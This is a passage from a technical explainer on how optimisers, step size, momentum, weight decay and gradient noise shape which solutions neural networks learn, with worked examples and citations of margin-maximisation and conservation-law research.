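Soudry and colleagues prove that convergence is this slow for almost all datasets. The error in direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains the rise, because larger weights increase the loss on every image the network still gets wrong.

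Larger steps don't remove the problem. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights still tend towards the largest-margin direction, but large steps can leave, and sometimes amplify, a component in other directions that is still present at any finite time.

### Networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to homogeneous networks, where multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property. The scaling changes the outputs, so it isn't a functional symmetry, but it never changes the predicted class.

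Yang and Ziyin derive the effect of this scaling from the same identity that gives the conservation laws. Here the length of the weight vector can change, whereas it is fixed for weights that feed a normalisation layer. The dot product of the gradient and the weights gives the rate of change, and the outputs determine that dot product.

For these networks the margin is the smallest q divided by the Lth power of the weight vector's length. Lyu and Li assume that at some point the loss is low enough to guarantee a correct answer on every training example. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. Any direction that the weights approach is a stationary point of the problem of finding the shortest weight vector for which every training example has q of at least 1.

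A stationary point, or KKT point, meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Its weight vector must be a sum, with nonnegative coefficients, of the gradients of q on the training examples where q is exactly 1. For a linear classifier, only the largest-margin direction meets these conditions.

The imbalance between layers matters less as the weights grow, like the conserved quantity in the two-weight model. The earlier ReLU neuron with u = 2 and v = 3 has an imbalance of −5. If training raises its output on the input 1 to 50, its weights become 6.90 and 7.25, which are nearly equal. But the logistic loss would by then be about 2 × 10⁻²², so the imbalance still matters in runs that stop earlier.

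A nonlinear network can have many stationary points, so its initial weights can affect the result however long it trains. Take two ReLU neurons with positive outgoing weights, and the training inputs (5, 0) and (−3, 4), both labelled +. In a first network, both neurons start along (1, 2). They respond equally to both inputs and never change direction. In a second, one neuron starts along (5, 0) and the other along (−3, 4). Each responds only to its own input, and neither changes direction. With balanced layers, the margin is 1.12 in the first network and 1.25 in the second. Both networks start in stationary directions, so gradient flow never takes the first to the larger margin. On the new input (1, −1), the first network always returns 0, while the second returns a positive number that keeps growing.

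Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives conditions under which a stationary point is at least a local optimum. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger result for two-layer leaky ReLU networks whose training data contain the negative of every input with the opposite label, as the two-weight example does. If a linear classifier can fit the data, sufficiently small random starting weights lead to the linear classifier with the largest margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) for m neurons, which is 99.9% for 11 neurons. But the result is fragile, because adding three well-chosen examples to a separable dataset can make training converge to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest.

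Lyu and Li's experiments confirm that the margin grows slowly. When they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

### A different optimiser, a different margin

All these results use Euclidean length to measure the weights. To first order, a gradient descent step lowers the loss more than any other step of the same Euclidean length. Other optimisers use different measures of step size, so they favour different margins.

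Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This removes most of the effect of the gradient's size, so Adam behaves much like a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. That method is steepest descent when the size of a step is measured by its largest coordinate.

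In the two-weight classifier, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so Adam moves both weights equally and keeps w1 − w2 constant instead of 2·w1 − w2. Starting from (0, 0), it moves in the direction (1, 1), while gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2). The output on the new input (3, −2) is positive along (1, 1), since 3 − 2 = 1, and negative along (1, 2), so the two optimisers classify it differently even though they share the same start, data and model. If we divide the margin by the largest weight instead of the Euclidean length, (1, 1) has the larger margin, 3 against 2.5.

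Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, treats a smoothed gradient as a matrix, keeps the directions in which that matrix stretches its inputs, and makes the amount of stretching equal in all of them. The matching measure of size is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. The spectral norm of a matrix with a single row equals the row's Euclidean length, so we can't use the two-weight model to distinguish Muon from gradient descent.

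A model with a 2-by-2 weight matrix can. Suppose its inputs are also 2-by-2 matrices, and its output is the sum of the products of matching entries. It trains from zero on one example, [2 1; 1 2], labelled +. This matrix stretches vectors along (1, 1) by 3 and vectors along (1, −1) by 1. Making both stretches equal to 1 gives the identity matrix, so Muon moves in that direction. On the new input [1 −2; −3 1], it disagrees with both other methods:

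| Method | Learned direction | Output on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | [2 1; 1 2] | −1 |
| Adam-like | [1 1; 1 1] | −3 |
| Muon-like | [1 0; 0 1] | +2 |

### Theorems for Adam and Muon

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove versions of these rules for networks with several layers. The direction Adam approaches is a stationary point for the margin when the size of the weights is measured by their largest coordinate. For Muon, size is measured by the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices.

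They credit Fan and colleagues (2025) with proving the largest-margin result for Muon and related methods on linear classifiers with several classes. They also credit Tsilivis and colleagues (2025) with proving that the whole family of steepest-descent methods converges to stationary points in homogeneous networks. The second proof does not cover momentum, the running average of past gradients that Adam and Muon use.

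Gronich and Vardi's theorems need stronger assumptions than Lyu and Li's:

- The network must be homogeneous and smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows squared ReLU.
- Training is continuous in time and uses the full dataset, with two classes.
- The learning rate must decay at a suitable rate, though slowly enough that the weights can still grow without limit.
- The weights must settle into a direction with a positive margin. The theorems assume this rather than prove it.

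The Adam theorem also omits the small stability constant that software adds to Adam's denominator. Because the gradient tends to zero, any fixed constant eventually dominates the denominator, and Adam begins to act like gradient descent. Wang and colleagues (2021), whose work Gronich and Vardi discuss, analysed a version with the constant and found that it favours the Euclidean margin. A forecaster therefore has to know how small the gradients will be when training stops. Baek and colleagues (2025) found that Adam can also depart from the full-dataset rule when it processes examples in a fixed order.

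Many developers apply Muon to a model's matrices and Adam to the remaining parameters. Gronich and Vardi show that the relevant size is then the larger of two numbers. The first is the largest coordinate among Adam's parameters, and the second is the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing this ratio can therefore change which solution training favours, as well as how fast training approaches it.

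To test the theory, they trained two-layer networks to sort 2,048 handwritten digits into odd and even, stopping at a loss of 10⁻⁸. Over ten random seeds, gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign-based method the largest coordinate margins. Ordinary ReLU networks followed the same pattern, though they seemed to violate the extra condition the proof requires for them. The experiment supports the claim about margins but doesn't test whether margins predict a network's answers on individual new digits.

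The theory applies less directly to large language models, whose skip connections and normalisation layers generally break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends margin results for gradient descent to some non-homogeneous networks. A more basic difficulty is that the theorems require the loss to approach zero, which can't happen for a language model when the same words continue in several ways in its training text.

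### Modular addition

Some researchers have used the margin to explain the internal method a network learns. In modular addition, the network receives two numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 and must return the remainder when x + y is divided by p. For p = 23, the answer to 15 + 12 is 4.

Trained networks often solve this task with neurons whose incoming weights trace a cosine over the possible numbers and whose outgoing weights trace a cosine of the same frequency. Such a network in effect places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating, so 27 steps around a circle of 23 positions end at position 4. A neuron of frequency k adds cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p) to the score of each candidate answer j, along with unwanted terms. The cosine is largest when j is the right answer.

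Morwani and colleagues (2023) connected these wave features to margin maximisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Morwani's group considered the average margin, which is the right answer's score minus the mean score, and a nonstandard measure of weight size, the ℓ2,3 norm. This norm is calculated by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes and taking the cube root.

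The choice of norm affects the prediction. If neurons square their input, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution by eight. Replacing one neuron with two that each contribute half as much leaves the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors unchanged, but raises the sum of the squared lengths by 26%. The ordinary Euclidean norm penalises splitting a contribution across many neurons, while the ℓ2,3 norm doesn't.

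He and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs (x, y) for p = 23, using AdamW, a variant of Adam. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. They prove that, for squared activations, most of the unwanted terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread and each frequency has the same number of neurons. When x and y differ, the right answer then scores 10.5 in suitable units, the wrong answers 2x and 2y (again taking remainders) each score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1.

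They also explain why the margin could matter long before the late phase that the earlier theorems describe. While the weights are small, the loss is approximately a constant minus the sum of these average margins, so lowering the loss raises that sum from the start of training. The neurons' frequencies are determined during this period, so the account doesn't depend on the extremely slow convergence in the two-weight example.

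This is good evidence that margins can explain a learned algorithm, but it doesn't meet the first section's standard for a forecast. Researchers had already found the wave features by inspecting trained networks, and training on every pair leaves no new inputs on which two solutions could disagree.

### Which frequency each neuron learns

The margin doesn't determine which neuron will learn which frequency, but the starting weights can. A randomly initialised neuron contains a mixture of all the frequencies. For each one, call the size of its wave in the incoming weights α, the size in the outgoing weights β, and the two phases φ and ψ. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. He and colleagues show that for squared activations, small starting weights and the full dataset, early training approximately follows

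dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D and dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D,

while D moves towards zero. The frequencies don't affect one another at this stage. Each grows faster when its waves are larger and better aligned, so a small early lead becomes a large one.

These equations keep α² − 2β² constant, which is the law for squaring neurons from the section on conserved quantities. He et al. find another conserved quantity, equivalent to α²·β·sin D. Because it stays constant, sin D has to shrink as the waves grow, which ties alignment to growth.

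Suppose two frequencies in one neuron start with equal α and β but misalignments of 30 and 60 degrees. When the first frequency's outgoing wave has grown a hundredfold, the second's has grown only about elevenfold. He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins when all the starting sizes are equal. When the sizes differ, in their simulations, frequencies that combine a large starting size with a small misalignment tend to win.

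This forecast uses only information available before training. The natural baseline is a random guess, which would be right for one neuron in 11. The proof covers only the early stage of training and squared activations. The trained ReLU network seems to rely on similar features, since it kept perfect accuracy when He and colleagues replaced its ReLUs with squares or absolute values. When they held out a quarter of the pairs, the network first memorised the remaining pairs with several frequencies per neuron, and weight decay later helped to remove the losing frequencies.

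A forecaster can predict the overall set of frequencies in a wide network without knowing the starting weights. If each of 512 neurons is equally likely to learn any of the 11 frequencies, the chance that a given frequency is missing is about 6 × 10⁻²². With 20 neurons, between one and two frequencies would be missing on average, and a forecaster would need the starting weights to tell which ones.

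## Correcting for step size, momentum and adaptive optimisers

The forecasts so far assume that a conserved quantity keeps its starting value throughout training. This is true under gradient flow, but developers train with finite steps, usually with momentum and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Each of these can change the quantity, and in simple cases we can calculate by how much.

### The change in one step

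Suppose two weights have to fit a·b = y, with loss r²/2 and error r = a·b − y. The slope of the loss is r·b for a and r·a for b, so a step of size η replaces a with a − η·r·b and b with b − η·r·a. When we square both and subtract, the terms −2η·r·a·b cancel:

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²)·old (a² − b²).

The regression section used this factor without deriving it. At a = 3, b = 0 and y = 1, the error is −1. A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (3, 0.3), which lowers the imbalance from 9 to 8.91 and shrinks the error to −0.1. Later steps therefore reduce the imbalance very little, and it ends at 8.909. With steps of 0.01 it ends at 8.995, and with steps of 0.001 at 8.9995. The change per step is proportional to η², but the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/η, so the total drift is roughly proportional to η.

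The length of weights that feed a normalisation layer can only grow, because the gradient is perpendicular to them. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (4, −3), a step of 0.1 leads to (2.6, 4.3), and the squared length rises from 25 to 25.25. Kunin and colleagues derived formulas for this kind of drift, and their curves almost perfectly matched logs from VGG-16, an image classifier trained for 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet photographs. However, the formulas for lengths and imbalances need the size of the gradients throughout the run, so they can explain the drift afterwards but can't forecast it.

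### The edge of stability

The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In a valley with curvature λ, a gradient step with step size η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last.

Neural networks usually don't diverge in such a run, though we might expect them to. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, credits this discovery to Cohen and colleagues (2021). In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the loss oscillates from step to step but falls over longer periods. In Litman's example, a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.5, the sharpness levelled off near 4.

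Litman also explains why training tends towards this value. A step of length d changes the loss by −(d²/2)·(2/η − c), where c is an average curvature along the step. Because the loss can only fall by a finite amount in total, the average of c, weighted by d², must approach 2/η if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit. A run that converges after little movement can stay well below the edge.

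For a·b = y, the sharpness at a solution is a² + b², which equals √(h² + 4y²) if h is the imbalance. Solutions with unequal weights are sharper, so a given step size can only settle at solutions with

|h| ≤ 2·√(1/η² − y²).

For η = 0.5 and y = 1, the limit is 3.46. If η is larger than 1/y, no solution is stable.

For example, suppose a run with η = 0.5 and y = 1 starts from (2, 0.4), where the imbalance is 3.84. Gradient flow would end at a solution with sharpness 4.33, above the limit of 4. Gradient descent overshoots, and a·b swings above and below 1. The swings grow until the error r reaches about 0.35 in magnitude, and each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r². Once the imbalance is low enough, the swings die out, and the imbalance settles at 2.98.

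### The averaged path

The central flow, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, describes the smooth path around which the weights oscillate. If the weights oscillate with variance σ² along the sharpest direction, where the curvature is λ, their average loss is about σ²λ/2 higher than the loss at the centre of the oscillation. The averaged path therefore descends the loss plus this extra term, which pushes it towards lower curvature. At the edge of stability, the variance takes whatever value holds the sharpness λ at 2/η. When λ is below 2/η, the variance is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

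Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, work out how this affects conserved quantities. For a·b = y, the oscillation always pushes the imbalance towards zero. The push ends when the oscillation stops, which generally leaves a nonzero imbalance within the limit above. In three runs with y = 1 and step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96, the final imbalance equalled the limit.

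They also studied a linear network with two hidden neurons, which has three conservation laws. The weights oscillated in only one direction at a time, but that direction changed during training, and no fixed combination of the three laws held for the whole run. In a ReLU network with three hidden neurons and 24 examples, their formula correctly predicted how fast each neuron's imbalance would drift and in which direction. The formula assumes that the oscillations don't switch any neuron on or off, an assumption that failed within ten steps in their longer runs.

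The limit gives only a range for the final imbalance. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses the exact gradient descent steps for a·b = 1 and finds that a run starting just beyond the edge overshoots into the stable region, as the run from (2, 0.4) did. He also derives an approximate law for the end point when the step size is slightly below 1. With η = 0.9 and a small starting error, an imbalance of 1.24 should fall to about 0.81, although any value below 0.97 would be stable.

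For step sizes between 1 and about 1.24, the weights can end up alternating forever between two points. With η = 1.1, both weights jump between 0.81 and 1.12, and the output between 0.66 and 1.25. The imbalance is zero, but the network never fits its target.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, prove a similar result for linear networks of any depth L. They start the last layer at zero and every other layer at a small multiple of the identity matrix. For a component of the target with strength s, the balanced solution has sharpness S = L·s^(2−2/L). If the step size is between 2/S and 2.83/S and the starting weights are small enough, the gap between the layers' squared strengths shrinks at every step and tends to zero. For s = 5, this range is 0.20 to 0.28 with two layers and 0.078 to 0.11 with three.

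In an example with two weights and a target of 5, gradient flow kept the imbalance between the weights constant. Gradient descent with a step size just below the stability limit reduced the imbalance for a while, then stopped reducing it. Beyond the limit, gradient descent removed the imbalance completely, so a forecaster should use zero there instead of the starting value.

Imbalance doesn't always shrink, though. Hofmann considers a network with several outputs, x·b, where x is a vector and b is a single weight. If x = (1, 0), b = 1 and the target is (1, 1), the imbalance |x|² − b² is zero. A step of 0.1 changes x to (1, 0.1) and leaves b at 1, so the imbalance rises to 0.01. It rises because the error points in a different direction from x.

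### Drift in ReLU networks

Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured how the difference between the total squared weights of adjacent layers drifts in ReLU networks without biases. Each step changes this difference by exactly η² times the difference between the layers' squared gradient lengths. Most of the networks had two layers and learned to sort 200 points in 20 dimensions into five classes, using the full dataset at every step and up to five random seeds.

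With very small steps, the difference drifted by less than 0.003%. Over four orders of magnitude in step size η, the total drift grew like η^1.16, so doubling the step size multiplied the drift by about 2.2. The exponent rose from 1.07 for two layers to 1.72 for eight.

Medeiros explains these values by splitting the error into directions with different curvatures. A direction that has converged contributes drift proportional to η, as in the example with a = 3 and b = 0. A direction that is still far from converging contributes drift proportional to η², because the number of steps is fixed. Mixing the two gives an exponent between 1 and 2. The resulting formula predicted the summed gradient differences in ReLU networks to within 14–27%. The formula requires the directions to evolve independently, and they don't at the edge of stability, where many neurons switch on and off. Medeiros reports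 that drift increased 5,500-fold there.

These are totals for whole layers, so they can hide neurons that drift in opposite directions, as some did in Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis's network.

### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, model it as a heavy ball rolling with friction:

(η/2)·(1 + β)·acceleration + (1 − β)·velocity = −gradient.

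Plain gradient descent, with β = 0, still has a mass of η/2 in this model, so its conserved quantities drift too. For a·b = y, once the initial transient has passed, the imbalance changes at the rate

η·(1 + β)/(1 − β)·[(da/dt)² − (db/dt)²].

When a is the larger weight, b moves faster and the imbalance shrinks. With β = 0.9, the factor in front of the bracket is 19 times as large as without momentum. The weights also move ten times as fast, which multiplies the squared speeds by 100, so the drift is 1,900 times as fast. Tanaka and Kunin find the same factor, (1 + β)/(1 − β)³, for weights that feed a normalisation layer. Cutting the step size tenfold to compensate for the extra speed still leaves 19 times as much drift per step as plain gradient descent at the original step size.

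This drift can be useful. Tanaka and Kunin trained VGG-11 networks on Tiny ImageNet, and in some of them they reset the length of every filter after each step. At a learning rate of about 0.001 the resetting made almost no difference, but at 0.03 the networks whose filters could grow were more accurate on test images.

Momentum also changes which symmetries give conservation laws. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) shows that, if r is small enough, a two-layer linear network with r hidden neurons has r(r + 1)/2 laws under gradient flow and r(r − 1)/2 with momentum. A two-layer ReLU network goes from r laws to none. For a linear network with two hidden neurons, the three laws that came from stretches disappear, and the rotation, which gave no law under gradient flow, now gives one. This happens because momentum adds kinetic energy, which a rotation preserves and a stretch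 changes.

The new law is a counterpart of angular momentum. Its conserved quantity is zero for every run that starts at rest, so a forecaster can't use it to predict where a particular run will end. The old laws can still hold approximately if the steps are small. In VGG-16, Kunin and colleagues found that a momentum coefficient of 0.9 mostly rescaled time, but at 0.99 the sum of the weights into a softmax began to oscillate.

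### Adam and sign descent

Sign descent, the simplified stand-in for Adam from the previous section, moves every parameter at the same speed. It breaks the usual conservation laws even with infinitely small steps.

Suppose two weights, a and b, start at (3, 1) and are trained until a·b = 8. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 8 and ends near (3.60, 2.22). Under sign descent both weights rise at the same speed, so a − b stays at 2 and training ends at (4, 2), where a² − b² is 12.

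The two end points compute the same function, but in a larger network the functions can differ. For example, we can train the diagonal network from the regression section, where β = a·b for each of two inputs, on the input (1, 2) with target 5, starting all four weights at 0.1. Gradient flow ends with coefficients (0.16, 2.42). Sign descent raises all four weights equally and ends with (1.67, 1.67). On the new input (1, 0), the first network returns 0.16 and the second returns 1.67. The imbalances start at zero and stay there in both runs, so checking them would not reveal the difference.

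In 2025, Marcotte and colleagues looked for conservation laws of sign descent. For a two-layer linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, the only law is that |a| − |b| stays constant, where a and b are the two weights. They found no conservation laws in numerical tests of wider two-layer linear networks.

Other results distinguish networks whose layers start balanced from those whose layers do not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that the imbalance matrix of a two-layer linear network can drift when an optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately, unless all the scales are equal. But *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) finds that layers that start exactly equal stay equal under idealised versions of sign descent, Adam and Muon, in networks already aligned with their target. For sign descent and Adam, that alignment must also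 match the individual weight coordinates.

An optimiser can break the conservation law and still find a good solution. In the matrix experiments of *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Muon started from weights of about 0.001 and built up a much larger imbalance than gradient descent, but still recovered the low-rank target almost exactly.

Sign descent also changes the sum of the weights into a softmax, which gradient descent keeps fixed. If the softmax gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and the first answer is right, the gradients with respect to its inputs are −0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to zero. Their signs sum to 1, so each step of sign descent lowers the total. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) proves that the sum is preserved by momentum, Muon and Shampoo, which like Muon works on whole matrices. Changing the sum doesn't itself affect the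 outputs.

Smaller steps may also reduce drift less with Adam. Medeiros measured a drift exponent of 0.56 for Adam, so a step size 100 times smaller would reduce the drift only about 13-fold, compared with about 200-fold for an exponent of 1.16. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), whose experiments extend to GPT-2 medium, reports that Adam has its own version of the edge of stability.

### Detecting the breakdown

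The linear neuron a·(w·x) from the section on layer scale shows how much is at stake. It starts with a = 0.1 and w = (10, 0), trains on the input (1, 2) with target 5, and has δ = a² − |w|² = −99.99. Plain gradient descent reaches zero loss at every step size below:

| Step size | Final δ | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | −99.99 | 4.98 |
| 0.01 | −99.8 | 4.99 |
| 0.02 | −96.7 | 5.34 |
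| 0.03 | −80.2 | 12.7 |

A forecaster can see the problem before training. The solution that gradient flow predicts has a sharpness of about 102, so gradient descent can settle there only if the step size is below 2/102, or about 0.0196. The prediction is therefore consistent with a step size of 0.01 but not with 0.02 or 0.03. Passing this check is necessary but does not guarantee that the prediction holds, because drift can also build up at step sizes below this limit.

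During training, a practitioner can log the imbalance of each neuron and compare it with its starting value. In the run with step size 0.03, δ rises to −98.6, −93.1 and −80.4 in the first three steps, so the log shows the failure almost at once. Several precautions make it more reliable:

- Calculate the imbalance in high precision, because it is a small difference between large sums.
- At the edge of stability, average the weights of two consecutive steps before calculating it, as Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis did, to remove most of the oscillation.
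- Log the squared gradient lengths of the incoming and outgoing weights too. For plain gradient descent, η² times their difference accounts for all the drift, so any remainder comes from something else, such as momentum or weight decay.
- Repeat a short run with half the step size and twice as many steps. Well below the edge, plain gradient descent should drift about half as much. With sign descent the drift will hardly change.

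No fixed limit on the percentage drift in δ guarantees an accurate prediction. At a step size of 0.02, δ changes by 3% but the output on (1, 0) changes by 7%. Most of δ comes from the part of w perpendicular to the training input, which contributes −80 and never changes, so the 3% is a much larger share of the part that can change. A better test is to recompute the prediction with the logged value of δ. With δ = −96.7, the equations for the end point give the correct output, 5.34, but this uses a measurement from the run that was supposed to be predicted.

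## Weight decay, gradient noise and the volume of each solution

Finite steps wear the starting imbalance down slowly and unevenly. Weight decay removes it even when the steps are infinitely small. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size at each step, in addition to the usual move against the gradient. Under gradient flow, each weight θ changes at the rate −(slope) − λθ, where λ is the strength of the decay. The slope terms cancel in the imbalance as before, and Kunin and colleagues find that what remains is

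imbalance at time t = e^(−2λt) × starting imbalance.

With λ = 0.01, 13.5% is left at t = 100. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so this takes 1,000 steps of size 0.1. Decay is often much weaker in practice. With a step size of 0.1, batches of 256 and λ = 0.0001, 100 passes through the 100,000 images of Tiny ImageNet would leave about 46%.

Under weight decay, the sum of the weights into a softmax shrinks as e^(−λt). Finite steps of plain gradient descent don't change this, so a forecaster can calculate the whole curve before training. For weights that feed a normalisation layer, decay shortens the weight vector while finite steps lengthen it. Once the two effects balance, each step of size η turns the vector by about √(2ηλ) radians, or 0.26 degrees at the settings above, whatever its starting length.

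### How decay changes the solution

Decay can also change what a network computes on new inputs. For a coefficient β = a·b, the decay penalty for a given β is smallest when |a| = |b|, where it equals λ|β|. Decay on two multiplied weights therefore acts like a penalty on the absolute value of their product.

The diagonal network from the regression section shows the effect. It trains on the input (1, 2) with target 5, and without decay a starting imbalance of 400 leads to the coefficients (1, 2). With λ = 0.01 it reaches the same point almost at once and then slowly leaves it:

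| Time | Imbalance | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 200 | 7.3 | (0.97, 2.02) |
| 300 | 1.0 | (0.65, 2.17) |
| 500 | 0.02 | (0.10, 2.45) |
| Limit | 0 | (0, 2.4975) |

The training error stays close to zero in every row, but the output on the new input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. A forecast based on the starting imbalance is right at t = 100 but badly wrong at t = 500. The other positive starting scales in that section lead to the same limit, so forecasting the output after long enough training requires knowing λ but not the starting values.

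Balance is a special case of a more general condition, that no symmetry of the network can make the weight vector shorter. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that if a tree tensor network can represent the target, every local minimum that meets this condition is a global minimum. Tree tensor networks are a nonlinear extension of deep linear networks.

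### Low-rank products in attention layers

The same argument applies to matrices. If a model uses two matrices only through their product, weight decay on both acts like a penalty on the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This penalty can push small singular values to exactly zero, which lowers the product's rank.

Suppose a two-layer linear network learns a task with components of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, using inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With λ = 0.4, weight decay subtracts 0.4 from each strength and stops at zero, leaving 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In a network with a single matrix, weight decay would instead divide every strength by 1.4, so all five components would stay above zero.

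Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the two penalties have the same local minima, within the rank limit set by the matrices' shapes. Under gradient flow the imbalance vanishes exponentially, so the difference between the penalties does too if the weights stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins long before training converges. Language models usually train with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same resting points with a different effective λ.

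They then varied the decay on attention layers alone. In a language model with 125 million parameters and in a vision transformer, stronger decay lowered the rank of both the query-key and the value-output products, measured as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their total. With decay of 0.25 on the feed-forward layers, the language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 11.63 without attention decay to 11.52 at 0.1, then rose to 11.58 at 0.25.

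In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained outside the study, matching rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal sizes. Weight decay should produce this balance, but the balance isn't evidence of low rank. Llama 2 also uses rotary position encoding, so its attention scores depend on more than the product of the two matrices, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Decay still balances the query and key coordinates in each pair against each other, and it can drive whole pairs to zero.

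Later measurements suggest that the effect is weak at ordinary settings. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters. At the usual decay of 0.1, the attention products in OLMo-2 were close to full rank, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had seen a noticeable reduction at the same setting. Decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product and barely changed that of the value-output product. So the theory gets the direction of the effect right but doesn't predict its size.

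Han and colleagues also found that loss before fine-tuning is an unreliable guide to what a model learns afterwards. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 140 tokens per parameter. Validation loss was slightly lower with weight decay of 0.1 (2.609) than with 0.3 (2.621), yet the model trained with 0.3 did better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Lower rank is one possible reason, but stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made the topic and sentiment of a text easier to read from the model's internal activity. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

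### Noise along symmetry directions

When each step uses a small random batch of examples, the gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. Every functional symmetry holds for every batch, so this noise has no component along a symmetry direction, and we might expect it not to change the imbalance.

The squared size of the noise still matters, because each step multiplies the imbalance of a product a·b by 1 − η²g², where g is now the batch's slope. Suppose the input 1 appears twice in the data, once with target 0 and once with target 2. The best product is 1, where the full gradient is zero and full-batch training stops. A batch of one example has a slope of 1 or −1 there. With η = 0.1, each step therefore removes about 1% of the imbalance, as weight decay of 0.05 would, and half is gone after about 70 steps.

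Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) describe a law of balance in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. For two weights, the imbalance shrinks at a rate equal to the step size times the variance of the slope, divided by the batch size. In their comparison on a model of this type, full-batch training conserved the imbalance, minibatch noise drove it to zero, and artificial noise of equal strength in every direction made it drift without limit.

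With more weights, noise and decay move training towards different settings. Noise moves the weights until the total gradient noise in the two layers is equal, while decay equalises the sizes of the layers. In a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs, 10 outputs and equal, independent variation in each, noise makes the first layer's squared size ten times the second's. Ziyin, Li and colleagues prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) that, for a broad class of symmetries, each set of settings connected by the symmetry typically has one point where the noise balances in this way. Training drifts towards this point from either side, so its position doesn't depend on where in the set training began. The point can lie at infinity, as it does for normalised weights without decay.

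This result holds only if the noise persists and training lasts long enough. If the network fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes and the remaining imbalance stays. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in large language models, which train on far more text than they can fit. With small steps or large batches, the drift is slow, and the loss can reach its minimum long before the layers balance. If training stops there, the solution still depends on the initial weights.

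In one test, they trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce 40 inputs, with extra noise in one of the 40 targets. After 10,000 steps, the internal representations closely matched the prediction from linear theory when the network was trained with minibatches, but were very different when it was trained with full batches. This is good evidence that noise can shape features in a small nonlinear network, but making the prediction requires knowing the noise in the data, which developers rarely do.

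### Noise that merges and silences neurons

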